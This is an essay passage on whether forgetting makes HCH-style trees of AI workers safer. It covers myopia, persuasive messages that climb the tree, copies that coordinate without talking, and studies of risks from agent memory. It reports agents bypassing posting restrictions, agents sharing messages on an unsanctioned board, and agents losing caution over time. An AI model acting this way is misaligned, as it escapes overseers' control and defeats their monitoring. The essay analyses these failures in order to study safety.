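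Written memory can bring large gains when the lesson fits into text. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (2025), Mirac Suzgun and colleagues let models keep notes from one test question to the next. In the Game of 24, the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. GPT-4o's success rate at this game rose from 10% to 99% after it found a short program that solves such puzzles, saved it and reused it. The saved program is like the improved tool in a car plant, since anyone can use it without the experience that led to it.

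Deciding what to save is harder when the lesson is less obvious. Anthropic says that an agent has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next, and describes a process called "dreaming" that helps Claude organise its memory and correct mistakes. Konrad's invented figures show why correction matters. Dreaming partly provides what Patel asked for, because the agent itself can carry lessons from one job to another. But the agent still relies on notes, even if they are better organised, and Patel's students had notes too.

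Training can store skills that nobody has put into words. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to imitate 1,000 successful runs in which a much larger model had divided up long texts. The small model improved by a median of 28% on four other kinds of task, made fewer mistakes and worked more than three times as fast. Every later session starts with this improvement, just as every node would if the person in HCH had practised dividing questions before anyone copied him. But the researchers chose the examples and ran the training between jobs, so the model still doesn't get better by doing the work, as an employee would.

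## Whether forgetting makes a tree of workers safer

Patel wants AI systems that learn on the job as employees do. But employees also learn which rules nobody enforces, and some spend years pursuing goals their employer never sees. A worker who disappears after each question has little chance to do either. It might therefore be better for HCH to have no memory, even if that makes the tree less capable.

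### Short lives are easier to copy and check

The case for trusting HCH begins with the idea that if a machine imitates a decent person exactly, its answers have the same properties as that person's. Yudkowsky doubted most of Christiano's scheme but found this idea exciting, because it avoids a problem with training a system on results. Suppose developers reward any program that solves a Rubik's cube. They can easily check that a program solves the cube, but not that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send phone signals. An exact imitation of an honest programmer wouldn't secretly add code to send those signals.

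Real imitations are inexact, and one that passes for the person could still differ from him in any way that people can't detect. Developers therefore have to compare the imitation with the real person, which takes less time if episodes are short. Yudkowsky considered a scheme in which many untrusted programs predict what a person will write and the organisers check their predictions. He estimated that removing the dishonest programs might take 14 million checks, each using a day of someone's thought, or 56,000 years of work at 250 days a year. With ten-minute episodes, 48 to a working day, the checks would take about 1,200 years. Christiano thought a better method would need far fewer checks, but each would still be quicker with short episodes.

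Developers can also test a node under the conditions in which it will work, because it runs for only ten minutes. Nobody can find out in advance how an employee will behave after ten years of disappointment.

In weak HCH, nodes learn from one another only through text. An auditor who distrusts an answer can read the questions that led to it and rerun any node to see what it does. A firm's culture and routines are much harder to inspect. But Christiano's ten-level tree has 1.1 billion nodes, and spending a minute on one answer from each would take more than 9,000 working years, so the auditor would have to read a sample or ask another tree for help.

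William Saunders, who worked on the security of such schemes, examined a stricter version that limits how much each node can read, so that no message is long enough to manipulate its reader. A critic replied that a tree able to run any program could still run a harmful one that arrives in harmless-looking pieces. Some software attacks work this way, stitching together fragments of the program's own trusted code. Saunders added that nodes may be harder to corrupt when they see less, but they are also less able to notice that something is wrong.

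### Myopia and the person who answers "42"

An agent is myopic if it judges its actions only by their results within the current episode. Let N be the value of those results, L the value of whatever follows in later episodes, and γ (gamma) the weight the agent gives to L. The agent then chooses the action with the highest

N + γL

and it is myopic if γ is zero. Suppose a plain answer is worth 5 now and nothing later, while a slanted answer is worth 4 now and 20 later because it influences what people ask next. A myopic agent gives the plain answer. An agent with γ above 0.05 gives the slanted one.

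A short life doesn't make an agent myopic. A dying man can spend his last ten minutes changing his will, and a Go program can run for years while optimizing only for the current game. HCH nodes are copies of a person, and people usually care about what happens after they leave the room, so a node that can't carry out a long plan alone can still write an answer that starts one.

Other copies may then continue the plan. Employees who want to cheat their employer have to find one another and agree on what to do, but copies don't, because an idea that occurs to one of them will also occur to any other in the same situation. They can therefore cooperate even though forgetting deprives them of a shared history.

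A commenter on a philosophy student's paper about iterated amplification argued that HCH is an agent that will ignore or mislead its users whenever its human would do so with the same resources. The resources matter because someone who wouldn't do something today might do it with a trillion dollars. In the commenter's contrived example, the person inside HCH knows that the reply "42" will save the world and that any other reply will doom it. When someone asks HCH for the capital of France, it replies "42" because the person would.

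The student had hoped for a meek assistant that works on whatever people ask, even if they ask the wrong question. The commenter answered that people trust HCH because it imitates a person, and a meek assistant would have to stop imitating that person whenever he preferred to work on something other than what was asked. The assistant would then need a separate argument for its safety, and the commenter had not seen one.

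Training might produce myopia more directly. Distillation can score each answer separately, so that what an answer causes in later episodes doesn't affect the model's score. Rohin Shah applied similar reasoning to current AI systems in a June 2026 interview. Companies were training models by reward on tasks that lasted a week at most, so he expected the models to learn to seek short-term reward, not to form ambitious long-term goals. This prediction about what training tends to produce applies less well to HCH, because if the person cares about the future, a model that imitates him accurately will act as though it does too.

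### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

Yudkowsky's "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", in which people route messages without knowing what the whole tree is doing, is also a reason to doubt that the tree is safe. Suppose a company wants to avoid paying refunds to elderly customers. One worker picks out everyone over 80 from a list, another shortens the instructions for claiming, and a third sets a deadline of seven days. Each worker might refuse if they knew the purpose, but none of them knows it.

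In this example somebody at the top has a bad intention, whereas in HCH the person at the top is a copy of the same decent person as everyone else. Yudkowsky was more concerned about work whose purpose no one in the tree understands. Good people operating a Turing machine don't make the program it runs good. Letting them depart from the instructions wouldn't help, because they wouldn't know when they should. He again used the example of Hessian-free optimization, which he doubted that people working for one day each could invent. People who don't understand the method can't tell whether the tree is using it for good or evil.

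Christiano replied that he had never argued that a system is safe because its parts are. In his view, systems become harmful through particular kinds of optimization, meaning a search for whatever scores best by some measure. He wants to build weak agents that do no harmful optimization internally, combine them into something more capable without introducing any, and repeat. If every step meets this condition, nobody needs to see the whole system.

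Yudkowsky gave an example of a step that wouldn't meet this requirement, in which a tree large enough to run a clever search looks for whatever makes its own members report the most approval. He expected the search to find ways of manipulating them, because people who live for one day are "not secure systems". Christiano agreed that well-meaning agents can carry out a harmful search, and that amplification works only if a tree can become more capable without carrying out such a search.

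The safety of HCH therefore depends partly on its capability. A node can refuse a step that looks wrong if the tree solves hard problems through steps that somebody understands, but the nodes' good intentions have little effect on the result if the tree can solve those problems only by running huge searches. Memory would help with some of this. A clerk who stayed at the refund company for a year might handle both the list and the deadline and work out what they were for.

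### How a persuasive message climbs the tree

Wentworth, who argued with Wei Dai about whether firms are evidence about HCH, described a way for a tree to go wrong without anyone intending harm or running a deliberate search. A node far down the tree ignores its question, replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know X, and adds an argument. If the argument is gripping, the parent passes it on, and so does the parent's parent. The message keeps moving up the tree whether or not X is true, even though the nodes that passed it on vanish.

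Suppose 1,000 of the billion nodes at the bottom of Christiano's tree send an alarm like this. An alarm has to get past eight nodes to reach the root. If each node passes it on half the time, about four alarms would arrive. If each passes it on 90% of the time, about 430 would arrive if there were room for them. But the root receives only ten answers, so the nodes along the way have to choose which alarms to pass on, and they are likely to choose the most persuasive.

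Choosing among more messages makes this worse. Suppose a reader's impression of an answer is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. If the reader picks the most impressive of ten answers, the error inflates the reader's impression of it by about 1.1 standard deviations on average, compared with about 2.7 if the reader picks from 10,000. The answer picked from 10,000 is also better on average, but the reader overrates it more. Copies of one person also share blind spots, so an argument that fools one of them will probably fool the next.

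A commenter compared such messages to attractors, which are states that a system returns to after a disturbance. If a message arrives slightly garbled, its reader may restore the persuasive part before passing it on. The commenter thought the dangerous messages would look more like ordinary human nature "turned up to 11" than like flashing lights that brainwash people.

Forgetting makes a tree less safe in one way and safer in another. A manager who has heard five false alarms from one department will be suspicious of the sixth, while a fresh node treats every alarm as the first. But once the root replies, all the messages that were competing inside the tree disappear, so a persuasive mistake doesn't carry over to the next question, whereas a firm can repeat one for decades.

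Wentworth said he would be much more optimistic if HCH could run experiments, since a test can show that an argument is wrong even when every reader finds it convincing. He also expected copies of himself to watch out for this kind of selection, though he wasn't confident that they would defeat it. He distrusted his own optimism, because most people probably think that a bureaucracy made up of copies of themselves would work better than existing ones.

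Small groups of AI sessions show some evidence of such selection. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had software search for a better way to organise a model's work on programming problems. The best arrangement produced three independent answers and had another session combine or choose among them. The original arrangement refused 36.3% of requests for harmful code, and the new one 5.6%. The researchers found that the choosing session favoured detailed answers, which were sometimes the more harmful ones. Telling it to pay attention to safety raised refusals only to 13.1%. The harmful requests came from outside, so this differs from Wentworth's case, but a preference for detail was apparently enough to make the group less safe than a single session.

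### Rotating officials

The German federal government regularly moves staff between posts to limit the build-up of relationships that could lead to corruption. *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (Klaus Abbink, 2004) tested this idea in a laboratory game. One player could offer a bribe to another, who played a public official. The official could keep the money and do nothing in return, or favour the briber with a decision that was inefficient overall.

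Abbink gave players a new, randomly chosen partner in every round and compared them with players in an earlier experiment who had kept the same partner throughout. With new partners, the amount paid in bribes fell by almost half, and inefficient decisions caused by bribery fell by two thirds. A briber with a regular partner can reward an official who returns favours and stop paying one who doesn't, but a briber with a new partner every round can only hope that the official will return the favour.

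The two groups played in separate experiments, so other differences between them could have contributed, but later studies broadly agree. In Bühren's *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (2020), officials who had taken a bribe were less likely to return the favour to a stranger than to a regular partner. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed themselves to returning favours. Rotation didn't change how many firms offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer inefficient decisions.

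These players remembered earlier rounds, and rotation only stopped them from building trust with a particular partner. HCH's copies forget more than the players did, but they trust one another from the start. The experiments are therefore better evidence that short-lived workers can resist an outsider, who has little time to win over any one of them. But an outsider who finds an offer that works on one copy can make it to all the others.

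### What NASA forgot and what it remembered

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. In its report that year, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's history and culture as well as the foam. NASA had made reforms after losing the shuttle Challenger in 1986, but the Board found that earlier practices had returned, including schedule pressure and too little concern when equipment didn't perform as designed.

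NASA kept a database of lessons from past projects, but engineers used it only occasionally. The Board contrasted this with the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which had taught the lessons of Challenger to more than 5,000 of its people. The lessons in NASA's database weren't part of its organizational memory in Walsh and Ungson's sense, because members weren't using them in their decisions.

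NASA's memory also contributed to the accident. Foam had come off the same part of the tank on at least six earlier flights, and those shuttles had all landed safely, so managers came to see foam loss as a maintenance problem. An engineer who had never heard of the earlier flights might have been more alarmed by a large piece hitting the wing, but wouldn't have known that foam kept coming off.

Workers in a tree that forgets can't grow used to a danger over twenty years, but they also can't learn from the tree's accidents. Someone outside the tree has to notice that an answer caused harm and then change the person, the instructions or the question. The copies in HCH get no equivalent of the Navy's course unless the person took one before being copied.

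The Board also observed that explanations and supporting evidence tend to drop out as information moves up a hierarchy. While Columbia was still in orbit, engineers used past tests to estimate what the foam might have done. They noted at the bottom of one slide that the tests had used pieces of about 3 cubic inches, while the piece that hit the wing was about 1,920 cubic inches, or 640 times as large. But the slide's heading suggested that the tests were reassuring. A tree could easily reproduce this fault, because HCH has many levels and evidence can drop out without anyone lying.

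### Where an AI agent keeps its memory

AI systems can keep memory in several places, and the safety claims for HCH depend on different ones.

| Where the memory is | What it holds | Safety claim that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| The node | Working context during one episode | Short behaviour is easy to sample and imitate, and leaves little time to find a way around a rule |
| The record | Answers, notes and saved states that others can read | Whatever passes between nodes is open to inspection |
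| The weights | What training has left in the model | Training has not taught the model to pursue aims beyond the episode |

A plan could survive from one episode to another in either the record or the weights, so the claim that a node carries no plan between episodes depends on both. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (2025) describes memory as what lets an agent pursue distant goals, and as part of the basis for anything resembling an intention.

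OpenAI's experience with one long-running model gives some support to keeping episodes short. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, its users had told it to post its results only in an internal channel. It spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions and published the results on a public website, following the instructions of the benchmark it was working on. OpenAI paused access to the model. It also found that a series of actions that each looked acceptable could lead to something no one would have approved, and it now has a monitor review the whole series.

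Forgetting also caused some of the trouble. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering their instructions during long work, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. A short node avoids this problem because its instructions are always recent. But if a tree does a month of work in ten-minute pieces, somebody has to repeat the user's restrictions in every question, and a node that never receives a restriction can't respect it. OpenAI gives no rates for these failures, so its account doesn't show how quickly the danger grows with session length.

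*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly what happens when agents keep notes from one job to the next. Office assistants handled emails and requests for a medical practice, a university registrar and, using real messages, the energy company Enron. At intervals, the researchers gave each assistant the same 40 test requests, once with its memory and once without. They attributed a violation to memory only if the answer was unsafe with memory and safe without it, and the unsafe part came from something the assistant had stored.

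In the medical and university tests, designs that searched widely through old material eventually failed this way on about 30% to 50% of requests. A design that kept only recent material stayed at around 10% to 20%, however long the assistant had been working. The trend mostly remained when the researchers shuffled the order of the stored material, so it came mainly from how much the assistants had stored.

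Nobody was attacking these assistants. In one example, an assistant had processed two emails offering severance pay, £15,000 to one employee and £25,000 to another. It summarized them as a range of £15,000 to £25,000 for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000. An HCH node that had seen neither email could not have made this mistake.

The percentages are far higher than a normal office would see, because Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose requests that had already caused trouble in a trial. Their main measure also leaves out any violations that memory prevented. But in a separate comparison on ordinary messages, assistants with memory committed more violations overall than one without.

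Other studies report similar effects. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, tested whether stored facts about a user's personality affect unrelated decisions. For instance, an agent that remembers a user's thrift might choose a cheap setting for a job where cost shouldn't matter. Such memories worsened the agents' choices at rates of 0.38 to 0.83 across eight models, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 for neutral memories. The researchers refined their 105 scenarios to bring out the problem, so these aren't everyday rates either.

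An agent can also learn a bad habit from success. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent that remembered how users had rated it. It behaved well for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had become much less safe, apparently because it had concluded that refunds earn good ratings. In 40 hand-written cases of this kind, leading models given the misleading memories usually chose what had worked before over what the user or the business needed. None did so without the memories.

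The same researchers gave a coding agent notes on strategy that it had distilled from its own ordinary programming work. Its refusal rate for harmful requests then fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. When they told it to treat the notes as reference material and decide for itself, the rate rose only to 66.9%. People could have read all the notes and would probably have seen nothing wrong. Inspecting the messages between workers is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems, even when the messages are in plain language.

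Records can also change as agents rewrite them. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) explains how repeated summaries can drift from the original facts, for instance by changing how strong a user's preference appears. It also explains how an agent's goals may drift as biases build up in its memory. Strong HCH has some protection against this because stored material never changes, so a node can go back to the first version. Weak HCH has no original to consult once the node that saw it is gone.

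The claim about readable messages also requires that workers use only channels people know about. About 1,200 OpenAI agents shared messages on an unsanctioned board in July 2026, although they were supposed to be isolated, according to an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research that Greenblatt (2026) summarises in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

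Most tests of stored memory measured leaks, poor judgement and lost caution, which forgetting can plausibly prevent. They didn't measure whether agents use memory to pursue a hidden plan over many episodes, so they provide little evidence about the most serious fear.

Ending a session or deleting its notes doesn't undo what training did to a model's weights. Shao and colleagues also examined models that had improved by setting themselves coding problems and learning from their attempts. All of them became less safe, although the training material contained nothing openly harmful. For one model, a further round of safety training raised the share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its share before the self-training.

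Iterated amplification differs from this because a human takes part in every round, and distillation is supposed to reproduce what the human's group would say. But iterated amplification also repeatedly trains a model on work that earlier versions helped produce. If a round of training weakened the model's caution or gave it an aim of its own, every later node would start with that change, even if it never appeared in a message between nodes.
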